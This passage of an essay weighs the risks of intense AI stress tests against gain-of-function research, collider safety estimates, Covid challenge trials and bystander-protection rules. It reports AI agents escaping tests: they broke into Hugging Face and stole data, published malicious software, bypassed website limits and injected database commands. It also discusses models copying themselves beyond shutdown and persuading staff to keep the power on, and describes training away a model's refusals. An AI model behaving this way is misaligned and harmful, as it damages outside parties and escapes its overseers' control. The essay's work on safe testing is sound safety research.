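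The Covid-19 pandemic revived the dispute, because some people believe the virus came from a laboratory. In 2025 President Trump ordered funding agencies to suspend or review projects that might involve dangerous "gain-of-function" research on pathogens. In July 2026 the government replaced case-by-case review with a ban on federal funding, as reported in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

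*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that the policy covers every pathogen, not just those that might cause a pandemic, and bans seven classes of experiment. They include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it evade the immune system and reviving an extinct one such as the 1918 flu virus. The ban also covers "mirror life", microbes that scientists might one day build from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. An independent board will take over reviews from the agencies that fund the work. Researchers who break the rules can lose their grants and be denied new federal life-science funding for up to five years.

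The policy gave agencies 120 days, until late November 2026, to issue detailed guidance. It doesn't cover privately funded research, and extending it to that research would require a new law from Congress.

Even some scientists who favour tighter rules feared the policy's vague wording would cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Lipsitch, who had argued for restrictions for more than a decade, thought the policy could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought its purpose was to discourage all research on infectious disease. Forty projects that agencies suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

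The tuberculosis projects are a warning for anyone who wants to ban a class of AI tests. The argument for a ban depends on harm without a clear limit, so it is much weaker when officials apply it to a treatable disease. A ban on "dangerous AI tests" could just as easily stop the sealed tests that protect the public.

### Tiny probabilities in physics

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists asked whether the explosion might set off a chain reaction that burned the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, later reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million. He said the calculated chance was slightly lower.

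Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no calculation that might have produced Compton's figure. The scientists' analysis gave strong physical reasons why the atmosphere wouldn't burn, but no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

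Compton's figure is still interesting as a record of the risk he was apparently willing to take. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so three in a million comes to about 7,000 expected deaths. Whether or not the world war justified that risk, almost nobody exposed to it knew that someone was deciding whether to take it.

Particle colliders raised a similar worry in peacetime. Around 1999, critics asked whether a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might create a "strangelet", a speck of hypothetical matter that would convert everything it touched into more of the same and eventually destroy the Earth. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this impossible. They also pointed out that cosmic rays, which are particles from space, have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or visibly converting the stars.

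One group of physicists calculated from the survival of the stars that the chance of disaster in ten years of running the collider was below 1 in 50 million, and called this bound safe. Kent multiplied it by the world's population of 6 billion and got up to 120 expected deaths. He doubted that anyone would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people. By the same calculation, a second group's most cautious bound, 1 in 100,000, allowed up to 60,000 expected deaths. In an earlier draft, that group had described a bound ten times weaker as leaving a comfortable margin of error, but it withdrew the remark after Kent's criticism.

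Kent stresses that these numbers are upper bounds and the true risk may well be zero. The survival of the stars just can't rule out a risk smaller than 1 in 50 million. But anyone who relies on that bound alone has to be willing to run the experiment even if the risk is that high.

Kent then asked what limit would match the rules for other hazards. British guidelines on nuclear waste set a target of less than one in a million a year for the risk of events that might kill about five people. For an event that would kill everyone in the world, the same expected number of deaths gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or one in a million billion. Kent roughly calculated that the limit falls to 10⁻²² if the lives of future generations count too.

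One objection is that this ignores the benefits of physics. Kent accepts that a discovery might one day save many lives, and that the chance of this needn't be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. But he argues that physicists should then say the benefits justify the risk, rather than that the risk is too small to mention. He also wants people with no stake in an experiment to help set the acceptable limit before anyone plans to run it.

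### When the safety argument is wrong

A limit of 10⁻¹⁵ creates a practical problem, because the people who calculate risks make mistakes far more often than that. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the chance of disaster only if its own argument is sound. The overall chance also includes the possibility that the argument is flawed:

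P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The possible flaw adds a risk of 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million. The total is then just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the reported risk. Nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw, so recalculating the 1 in a billion more precisely would barely change the total.

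A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The strangelet calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far more than the risk the physicists were trying to measure.

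Ord and colleagues report that that calculation also had a flaw. If a disaster of this kind had already destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to notice, so our survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed and corrected the flaw only after the Brookhaven collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still very low.

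Other mistakes have hurt bystanders. In 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model had left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Even Lipsitch and Inglesby had to correct their article, which originally gave the death toll of a pandemic as 2 million to 1.4 billion, a range that doesn't follow from their own inputs.

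The same method makes Fouchier's figure look much less reassuring. If his estimate has a 99% chance of being right, and the true risk otherwise is 1 in 10,000 a year, the lowest figure in the 2014 estimate, then the overall risk is about 1 in a million a year. If a pandemic killed 17 million people, that would be about 17 expected deaths for each year the laboratory operated.

A flaw could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than reported, but a risk of 1 in a billion has very little room to fall and a lot of room to rise. A better objection is that the 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if the argument fails is a guess. Ord and colleagues admit that this is the hardest number to estimate, and the result depends on it completely. If it were 1 in a billion instead, the possibility of a mistake would add almost nothing to the risk.

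For that reason the method is more worrying for viruses than for colliders. Nobody has observed a strangelet, so disaster might still be extremely unlikely even if every safety calculation were wrong. But viruses are known to spread between people and to infect laboratory workers. Lipsitch and Galvani say that a laboratory accident probably caused the return of a flu strain in 1977, though Fouchier replies that nobody knows what happened.

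Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent safety arguments, so that a second can hold if the first fails, and having one team assess the risk while another tries to prove the assessment wrong. They don't conclude that physicists should never have switched on a collider. A review of the Large Hadron Collider layered its arguments in this way to address the fear that the collider might create a black hole. It argued that a tiny black hole would evaporate. It also argued that one that didn't evaporate would probably keep its electric charge, and so would be harmless in the collider if it was harmless in nature, and that if both arguments failed, old stars would already have shown the danger.

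### Why an absolute rule is hard to state

Taken literally, a rule against any act that might cause unlimited harm would forbid almost everything. No one can prove, for example, that dropping a pencil won't somehow end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out.

That answer keeps the rule from banning pencils, but it weakens the case for banning experiments, because refusing an experiment can also have a worst outcome with no clear limit. If the ferret research could have led to a vaccine in time for a natural pandemic, stopping it might have led to hundreds of millions of deaths. A rule based only on the worst outcome can't settle a choice between two options that could both end in catastrophe.

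The ban is more plausible if it applies only where people understand how the harm could start and spread out of control, and where the case for safety depends on a single barrier or argument. Under these conditions, the ban would not cover pencils, and probably not well-reviewed colliders, but it would still cover creating a deadly virus that spreads easily among people. Applying the conditions requires judgement, so the ban is no longer quite absolute, but a researcher couldn't avoid it just by promising a larger benefit.

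### Which AI tests belong in this class

Most hacking tests don't risk irreversible harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did real damage, but the company could rebuild its machines, and OpenAI could still shut down the research model behind most of the attack. Testers can also learn from records of such incidents, even incomplete ones.

The case is different if a test could leave people unable to stop the model. An AI model is a set of files that can run on any sufficiently powerful computer. If a model copied those files to machines outside its developer's control, shutting down the original would no longer be enough, and the copies might make more copies. OpenAI's ability to halt a job within 35 seconds would not help against a copy running on someone else's computers.

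Training a model to be as dangerous as possible comes closest to the ferret experiments, because the testers create a hazard that didn't exist before. Training a small model this way adds little danger if anyone can already download a stronger one, but training a developer's strongest model to hack, deceive its overseers and avoid being shut down could add a great deal.

The model would also still exist after the test. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted risk assessments to include theft, by laboratory staff or outsiders, and a thief can steal an AI model just by copying it. A developer should refuse to build such a model at full strength. It might learn nearly as much from weaker or narrower versions, and the claim that nobody will ever steal or release the full one is the kind of safety argument that is likely to contain a mistake.

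Testing a model that may already be able to resist being stopped is a harder case, because the danger exists before the test begins. No one should run such a test with an open internet connection. A short test on sealed machines, with a power supply that staff can cut by hand, is easier to defend because each barrier could hold if another failed. But a model that could persuade someone on staff to connect a cable might also persuade them to leave the power on, so the barriers may be less independent than they look.

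Sceptics may say this argument resembles "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which someone demands your wallet by promising or threatening something so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh the money. Price replies that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because many leading researchers think the chance of disaster is far from tiny. That reply is fair for AI as a whole, but it doesn't show that any one test has more than a tiny chance of ending in disaster. A ban on a particular test therefore still needs evidence about what the model being tested can do.

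### The danger of leaving a model untested

People who oppose a ban argue that releasing an untested model is more dangerous than testing it. A test exposes outsiders to a few thousand supervised runs. After release, millions of people, including criminals, may use the same model, and the developer may not learn of a dangerous ability until it has harmed someone.

Suppose, for illustration, that releasing an untested model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe. Testing it first would reveal enough to halve that chance, but the test itself has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the same catastrophe. Testing and then releasing the model carries a total risk of about 0.051%, compared with 0.1% for releasing it untested, so banning the test would nearly double the risk if the model were released anyway.

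But here too the developer could choose not to release the model. If it also keeps the model switched off and its files secure, the remaining risk may be far below 0.051%.

Not running a test protects the public only until another company releases an equally dangerous model. The virologist Ron Fouchier made a similar argument about viruses. He thought the next flu pandemic was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory, because natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years.

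A larger danger elsewhere justifies the experiment only if the experiment reduces that danger. Lipsitch and Inglesby complained that the ferret research had no visible effect on preparations for a natural pandemic. Someone testing a model that might resist being stopped would have to say who could use the results to protect themselves against a rival's model, and what those people would do differently.

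A ban on testing also achieves little if the model stays in use. Cancelling a test differs from deciding not to create a virus because the model already exists. If the developer's own staff keep using it to write code, with access to the company's network, that use may be riskier than the cancelled test.

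## What a more intense test reveals, and whether a safer one would do

An intense stress test may protect the same people it endangers. The owner of a small website might be safer if laboratories test AI systems intensely, even though a test could harm the site, because an ability that testers miss may do far more harm after release.

Outsiders who bear the risk of a test benefit from it only if the result can lead somebody to act differently, such as by delaying a release or strengthening a filter.

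### What a result is worth to outsiders

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is a dangerously good hacker (all figures here are invented). If it is, releasing it with ordinary safeguards would cause $200 million of harm, which stronger safeguards would prevent. A sealed test would detect the ability 80% of the time, and a test on the open internet 90% of the time.

If the developer will use ordinary safeguards unless a test gives it a reason not to, the sealed test prevents 0.1 × 0.8 × $200 million = $16 million of expected harm. The open test prevents $18 million. The internet connection therefore prevents an additional $2 million of expected harm to outsiders, before subtracting any harm the test causes.

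A more cautious developer would use the stronger safeguards unless a test showed that they were unnecessary. Outsiders would then be safest if nobody ran a test. A sealed test would wrongly clear a dangerous model 20% of the time, which adds 0.1 × 0.2 × $200 million = $4 million of expected harm. An open test would add $2 million, plus any damage it did during the test. The developer and its users gain from testing because they may avoid safeguards that cost money and block some harmless requests.

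Whether an intense test protects bystanders depends on what the developer would do without it. Developers sometimes add safeguards before a danger is confirmed. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological misuse because its tests could no longer rule out a serious danger, although they hadn't established one either. Anthropic didn't need a riskier test to make that decision.

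### A scale of intensity

Testers can make a test more intense in several ways. Each shows them something that written questions don't, but most put somebody new at risk.

| Step | What it adds | Whom it newly exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | What the model knows | Almost nobody, unless dangerous answers leak |
| An agent in a simulation | Whether the model can carry out a long task | People whose systems it reaches if containment fails |
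| Safeguards switched off | What the model can do when nothing stops it | The same people, who lose the protection of the filters |
| Further training | What a skilled attacker could add | Anyone a thief could harm with the new version |
| Real network access | How the model deals with real systems and people | Every person or firm it can reach online |
| Human volunteers | Whether people can make use of the model's help | The volunteers, and anyone they might later harm with what they learn |
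| Physical laboratory work | Whether the help works with real materials | Laboratory staff, and the public if the materials are dangerous |

Testers can combine these steps in any order, and which steps they combine matters more than how many. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the break-ins it found in July 2026. Switching those safeguards off did little harm in sealed environments but was dangerous in the few with an open connection. In 2025, by contrast, researchers ran a test that included the last two steps in the table and put the public at very little risk.

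### The Active Site trial

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. This might have meant that a beginner with o3 could do a virologist's work, or only that o3 was good at answering questions. Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran a randomised trial to find out.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without their safety filters.

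Participants had five tasks: measuring liquids accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The middle three are the core steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. All participants had safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI, but staff didn't teach them laboratory methods, so they had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included useless ones. The staff who graded the samples didn't know which group had produced each one.

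Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without it, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before failing. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

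The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge effect but not against a moderate one. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. The participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten of those with AI never uploaded a picture to the model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models are also now about a year and a half old, so the result is weak evidence of how much a beginner could do with today's.

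Hong and colleagues also took careful precautions. The virus participants made was a type that causes no disease, and it carried a gene that makes cells glow green. The bacteria were a harmless laboratory strain, and the human cells had tested negative for human pathogens. The researchers kept the tasks biologically separate, so participants practised each stage of making a virus without joining the stages into a dangerous process. An ethics board approved the trial, and experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing the results.

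The harmless materials removed most of the danger but kept the difficult part of the work, much like a weakened strain in a challenge trial. The main remaining risk to outsiders was that a participant would later misuse the skills, which is also a risk of an ordinary biology course.

They also made the trial less realistic. It didn't measure whether participants could obtain materials, equip a laboratory and join the stages together, as a real attacker would have to. These omissions probably make an attack look easier than it is, while the limited time and the participants' inexperience with AI make it look harder.

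### What METR learned from it

A METR researcher who helped lead the trial drew five lessons from it in an article for METR. The most awkward lesson is about time. A developer usually has a few days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, but the trial took a team of four more than a year to organise and another eight weeks to run. Four new frontier models came out while it was running.

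METR's researcher proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quick written tests that developers use for each release are still reliable. That works if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release and the danger in the meantime is tolerable. It doesn't work for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't take it back.

Money is less of an obstacle than finding skilled organisers. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known set of written biology questions. Trials of whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons would be even harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and the work itself could be dangerous. The article also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good filters can take months to develop.

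The result surprised most of the experts who had tried to predict it, and several people lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat. These revised estimates are useful, but they are not changes to a release or a safeguard. If a developer loosened a filter because of the result, biologists with legitimate questions would benefit directly, and outsiders would be slightly less protected.

### Artificial tests can err in both directions

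Written questions had made AI look more useful to beginners than it turned out to be in the Active Site trial. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) explain why this can happen in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. Written tests, and many attempts to provoke a model into giving dangerous answers, stop once the model answers, so they don't show whether a person could use the answer or could have managed with a search engine.

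Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring uplift, the success rate of people with AI divided by the success rate of people without it. In the Active Site trial, uplift was 1.25 for growing cells and 0.79 for the whole core sequence. They want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying uplift, such as a fivefold increase, because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm.

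Artificial tests can also make a model look too safe. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a hard virology design exercise in which every novice received the published paper that documents the method. The exercise therefore mostly measured how well people could interpret a paper with or without AI. AI might have been very good at finding the right paper, so giving it to everyone probably reduced the measured benefit of AI.

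Experts who run such studies worry about both kinds of error. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 of them for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*. One who works on cybersecurity doubted whether the test networks were realistic enough. Another complained that studies measure how well people use AI now, while those deciding on a release want to know how well people will use it in a few years, after much more practice.

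Giving today's beginners real viruses would make the trial far more dangerous without showing how skilled they will be in 2028. Training the participants to use AI better would answer that question more directly, at no risk to anyone outside the trial.

For other questions, testers need to know how well a harmless task predicts a dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether results on one safe task predict results on similar tasks before relying on it. Their example of strong performance is a prediction that explains more than a quarter of the variation. That is a low standard for a decision about a dangerous model, and testers can't check the prediction directly on the most dangerous tasks because they are trying to avoid running them. Still, checking on similar tasks is better than assuming that a realistic-looking task predicts well.

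### OpenAI's worst-case training study

In 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to publish gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which anyone could download and change. Attackers could train away its refusals or train it to be better at causing harm, and OpenAI could not withdraw it. A test of the model as released would have missed this danger.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore modified the model as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker was a skilled group with at least a million dollars' worth of computing but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods, first rewarding the model for answering unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 capture-the-flag hacking challenges.

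The biology training made a large difference on some tests. On questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version did better than human experts. The retrained version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking training barely helped. No version solved any of the larger simulated networks without hints, and the model mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

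Overall, the retrained versions performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the study and agreed that gpt-oss didn't reach that level either. On most of the biology tests, another model that people could already download did about as well. OpenAI kept the retrained versions to itself but published gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to the decision to publish.

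This was a good use of an intense test because the decision was irreversible, the study addressed it directly, and the risk to outsiders was small. A thief who stole the retrained model would have gained little, since anyone with enough skill and money could soon repeat the training on the published version. The risk would have been much greater if the model had turned out to be dangerous, because OpenAI would then have had to guard or destroy a hazardous version of a model that nobody outside the company could download.

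It is less clear how much the most intense part of the study added. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending the refusals and adding a browser. Someone who had taken only those steps would have reached much the same conclusion, though they couldn't have been sure without trying the rest.

Wallace and colleagues also admit that a real attacker might do better with more data or better tools. For example, their hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software. So even a deliberate attempt to find the worst case gives only a lower limit on what the model could do.

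The researchers didn't always need to run a more intense test to learn what it might show. To see whether more attempts would make up for the model's lack of skill, they measured how often it succeeded within a given number of attempts and extended the curve, a method that is uncertain but endangers nobody. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. An attacker searching for flaws in a private copy of some software could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on somebody else's network probably couldn't.

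### What live internet access adds

After finding its first three incidents in July 2026, Anthropic called for a broader discussion of how to test powerful agents safely and realistically, and in particular how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks. By October it had cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions, both in tests and in internal use.

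Live internet access often adds little to a test of whether a model can hack. A model that breaks into a realistic sealed network has shown that it can, and the developer can strengthen the safeguards without watching it attack anything else. A live test can change the answer only if the model fails the sealed one, perhaps because the sealed test was artificial. The strongest hackers are the most dangerous models to put online, and the sealed test will usually have already shown what they can do.

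In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues let their hacking model browse the web, after blocking sites that contained solutions. The model didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. The models of 2026 are much stronger and might make better use of the web, but the result is a good reason not to assume that web access is valuable.

It is harder to find out whether a model would attack strangers without being asked to. Anthropic learned a great deal about this from its accidents, including that its models could be reckless in ways its sealed tests hadn't revealed. A defender of live access could say that without it, nobody would have thought to look for this behaviour.

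That may be true, but the accidents also show that the real internet isn't always a realistic test. The model that published malicious software had decided it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026 and partly because it didn't recognise the genuine certificates securing its connections. Its conduct is still alarming, but we can't tell from it what the model would have done if it had believed the targets were real. A tester could have learned the same thing from a convincing copy of the registry.

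Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it could use replays and simulated exercises to change one detail at a time and see the effect, which would have been impossible with real victims. So the best argument for live access is that it may reveal a kind of behaviour nobody has thought of. That argument doesn't justify continuing to expose strangers once testers know about the behaviour and can simulate it.

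Testers can also allow limited internet access. In the Active Site trial, participants without AI could read online forums but couldn't post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging. These limits were meant to stop participants from getting outside help, but similar limits on models would protect strangers from fake requests and harmful files.

Read-only access to live sites isn't completely safe, because an attacker can hide commands to a website's database in what looks like an ordinary request. One of Anthropic's models used this method when it broke into a real company's application. A stored copy of the relevant pages avoids the problem. But the copy will be out of date and incomplete, and it contains no people for a model to try to deceive, so a few questions will still need real people, who can be volunteers.

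### The promise of Covid-19 challenge trials

The Covid-19 pandemic gives a good example of people justifying a deliberate risk by a predicted benefit that could be checked afterwards. In *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (2020), Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed infecting volunteers to speed up vaccine approval. Lipsitch had opposed the ferret experiments because they might start a pandemic. A Covid-19 trial could not do that, since the pandemic had already begun.

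By July 2020 the disease had killed more than 500,000 people, and getting a vaccine even a month earlier might have saved a great many lives. Eyal and his co-authors planned to limit the danger to volunteers by choosing healthy people from low-risk age groups who were likely to catch the virus soon anyway, and by monitoring them closely.

Critics doubted that challenge trials would save time. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, warned against overlooking how long they take to set up, including developing the strain of virus. Evans (2020), in *Human Infection Challenge Studies*, argued that there had to be some expectation that a successful trial would get vaccines to people sooner, not just the possibility of a faster vaccine.

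*When Is Social Value Proportionate to Research Risks?* treats this practical doubt as the most convincing criticism. Even if a trial's risks are low enough for a large benefit to justify them, the trial may still be wrong to run because the benefit is too unlikely.

### The World Health Organization's criteria

In May 2020 the World Health Organization published eight criteria for Covid-19 challenge trials, without endorsing or rejecting the trials themselves. As Jamrozik and the other members of its working group set them out, a trial needed all of the following:

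- a strong scientific justification
- potential benefits that could reasonably be expected to outweigh the risks
- consultation with the public, experts and policy-makers
- coordination between researchers, funders, policy-makers and regulators
- a site that met the highest scientific and ethical standards
- volunteers at low risk of serious illness
- review by a specialised independent committee
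- rigorous informed consent

Under the second criterion, researchers should estimate, as far as possible, how much sooner the trial would make a vaccine available and how many lives that would save. A general claim that vaccines save lives is not enough. Researchers should then compare the trial with other designs and use a less risky one if it could provide the same information.

The fourth criterion addressed the risk that nobody would act on the results. Researchers should ask regulators early how they would use data from a challenge trial, for example whether they might authorise a vaccine on that basis or only choose candidates for larger trials. The equivalent for a stress test would be to agree with whoever controls the release on what they would do in response to each result.

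The working group said researchers had to assess the risks and benefits to volunteers' contacts separately. To protect those contacts, it wanted volunteers to stay in a facility with strict infection control until they were no longer infectious, and staff to wear protective equipment. It also warned against running trials when local hospitals were under the most pressure, because a trial could then harm outsiders by taking beds, staff or equipment they needed.

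The organisation issued newer guidance in 2025, covering challenge trials in any public health emergency. CIDRAP's *Standard Operating Procedures* lists the guidance's seven criteria, which largely match the earlier ones but combine coordination and public and expert engagement into one. Researchers still have to show they expect the benefits to outweigh the risks.

### Whether the benefit arrived

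According to *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022), the first Covid-19 challenge trial began infecting volunteers at the Royal Free Hospital in London in March 2021. This was ten months after the World Health Organization published its criteria for such trials. Britain had authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, so the trial came too late to speed up the vaccines that mattered most, as critics had said it would.

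Supporters of a challenge trial were not foolish, because in the spring of 2020 nobody knew how quickly ordinary field trials would finish. Those trials finished fast because the virus was spreading so widely. But the chance that they would was a reason to expect less from a challenge trial, since it would then save less time.

The London researchers gave 36 healthy young adults a small dose of the virus. Of the 34 in the main analysis, 18 became infected, and none of the volunteers had a serious adverse event. The WHO credits the Covid-19 challenge trials with providing data on coronavirus infection and on the accuracy of diagnostic methods. This benefit was much smaller than the one that had made the proposal attractive.

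Chiu and Hampshire (2025) report in *Response to comment about article ‘changes in memory and cognition’* that the World Health Organization's criteria guided the trial's design and that the team consulted the public extensively. Keeping volunteers in isolation made it much easier to justify the trial to outsiders, even after its main benefit had disappeared. If the researchers had sent infectious volunteers home on the grounds that a faster vaccine would save thousands of lives, the volunteers' families would have borne a serious risk for a benefit that never came.

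### Benefits forecast in advance

People also predicted the results of the Active Site trial poorly. Before it started, its planners assumed AI would more than double the share of participants who completed the core tasks. In a separate survey, experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records) expected the same.

| Share completing the core tasks | Without AI | With AI |
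|---|---|---|
| The planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial was still useful. A test is worth more when people can't predict its result, and this one corrected a widespread mistake. But if testers can't predict the result, they also can't confidently predict what good the test will do.

A forecast benefit usually depends on several things going right. For a Covid-19 trial to deliver vaccines sooner, researchers had to prepare the virus strain in time, regulators had to accept the results, and manufacturers had to be able to act on them. If each step had a 60% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be about 22%. Because each step sounds likely on its own, it is easy to treat the benefit as likely too.

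The benefit of a stress test depends on a similar chain, which is shorter when the developer has a specific decision to make, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Predicted benefits are harder for outsiders to judge when the results are secret. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with experts, who expected to leave three unpublished for commercial or security reasons.

Precautions depend much less on forecasts. Using a harmless virus in the Active Site trial would have protected the public whether or not AI helped the participants, and isolating the volunteers in London protected their families even though the vaccine had already arrived. A sealed network also protects strangers even if the test turns out to be useless.

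## Who should approve the risk, and who should pay for harm

In most cases, testers decide whether the risk to outsiders is acceptable. But they usually want to run the test, and they have often been wrong about what a test would achieve. A strict limit does little for bystanders if an optimistic tester estimates the risk, so a looser limit applied by someone with no stake in the result might protect them better. Those who put consent first would leave the judgement to the people at risk, but when testers can't find or ask those people, someone else has to judge for them.

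### What American research rules leave out

US federal rules list the criteria a study must meet before an ethics board can approve it, and the criteria on risk mention only participants. The rules mention outsiders in two other places. Boards must consider the fetus when a pregnant woman joins a study, and they must have a procedure for promptly reporting unexpected problems that involve risks to participants "or others". If a volunteer infects a flatmate, the board should hear about it afterwards, but the rules don't require it to consider the risk to the flatmate before approving the study.

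The rules don't prohibit review boards from asking about risks to bystanders, and many boards do ask. Resnik (2008), in *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects*, found writers divided over whether boards should. Some doubted it because the rules don't mention outsiders. Others argued that researchers should avoid harming anyone, including people outside the study.

### The 2022 recommendations

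In March 2022 SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary, recommended in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that boards identify and try to minimise risks to "non-subjects". These are living people whom a study is likely to put at risk but who don't meet the legal definition of a research subject. To keep the extra work manageable, boards would review these risks only when they are greater than minimal. The committee was most concerned about people who don't know about the risk and can't protect themselves.

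SACHRP suggested judging each risk by its probability, its magnitude, whether researchers could foresee it, and its "causal proximity", or how directly the harm comes from the research. Suppose a volunteer with an infection lives in close quarters with a relative, who catches it and falls seriously ill. That harm is likely, serious, foreseeable and a direct result of the study. If doctors then give the relative a drug that causes a rare toxic reaction, SACHRP would leave the reaction out of the board's review because it comes from the drug.

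By these criteria, a board would have had good reason to question OpenAI's decision to restart its hacking test on July 7. Agents had already taken over an internal server, so a further escape was foreseeable. The theft of private data from Hugging Face was a direct result of the test. If one of Hugging Face's customers had lost a contract because its engineers were busy replacing access tokens, that harm would probably have been too remote to count.

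Of the four criteria, foreseeability is the weakest when applied to AI. SACHRP accepts that a harm may be common and still not foreseeable, if it has never happened before and earlier research gave no reason to expect it. A tester could use this to excuse any model's escape through an unknown software flaw. A board should ask whether the testers could foresee that the model would get out somehow, since nobody can list in advance every flaw it might use.

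The recommendations also cover only living individuals, so a board following them would consider the people whose data Hugging Face held but not the company's own losses. Boards are not required to follow the recommendations.

### Whether this is an ethics board's job

The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks that bystanders need protection but that ethics boards are the wrong bodies to provide it. *Third-Party Risks in Research* (Hausman, 2007) describes a University of Wisconsin board that had to consider transplanting a monkey's liver into a dying patient. The doctors hoped it would keep the patient alive until a human liver became available. The patient had little to lose, but the transplant might have introduced a new infectious disease into the human population. The board was assured that others knew about the danger to the public, and it considered only the risks to the patient.

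The board had spotted the danger, and no other committee was obviously better placed to deal with it. Hausman still gives four reasons against giving boards the job. First, deciding how much risk the public should bear is a matter of policy, and boards have no way to coordinate their decisions or refer general questions to a legislature. Second, research without human participants can also endanger outsiders, and boards don't review it. Third, protecting outsiders may conflict with protecting volunteers. Fourth, outsiders need stricter standards because, unlike volunteers, they haven't consented, and a board that handles both groups may apply the same standard to each.

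The possible conflict with protecting volunteers is the least persuasive of these arguments. Keeping volunteers in quarantine for longer protects outsiders but burdens the volunteers. Somebody has to make that trade-off, and a board that ignores the outsiders makes it badly. The argument about research without human participants is much stronger. A rule that protected people from an infectious volunteer but not from an escaped laboratory virus would make little sense, and hacking tests are an even clearer case.

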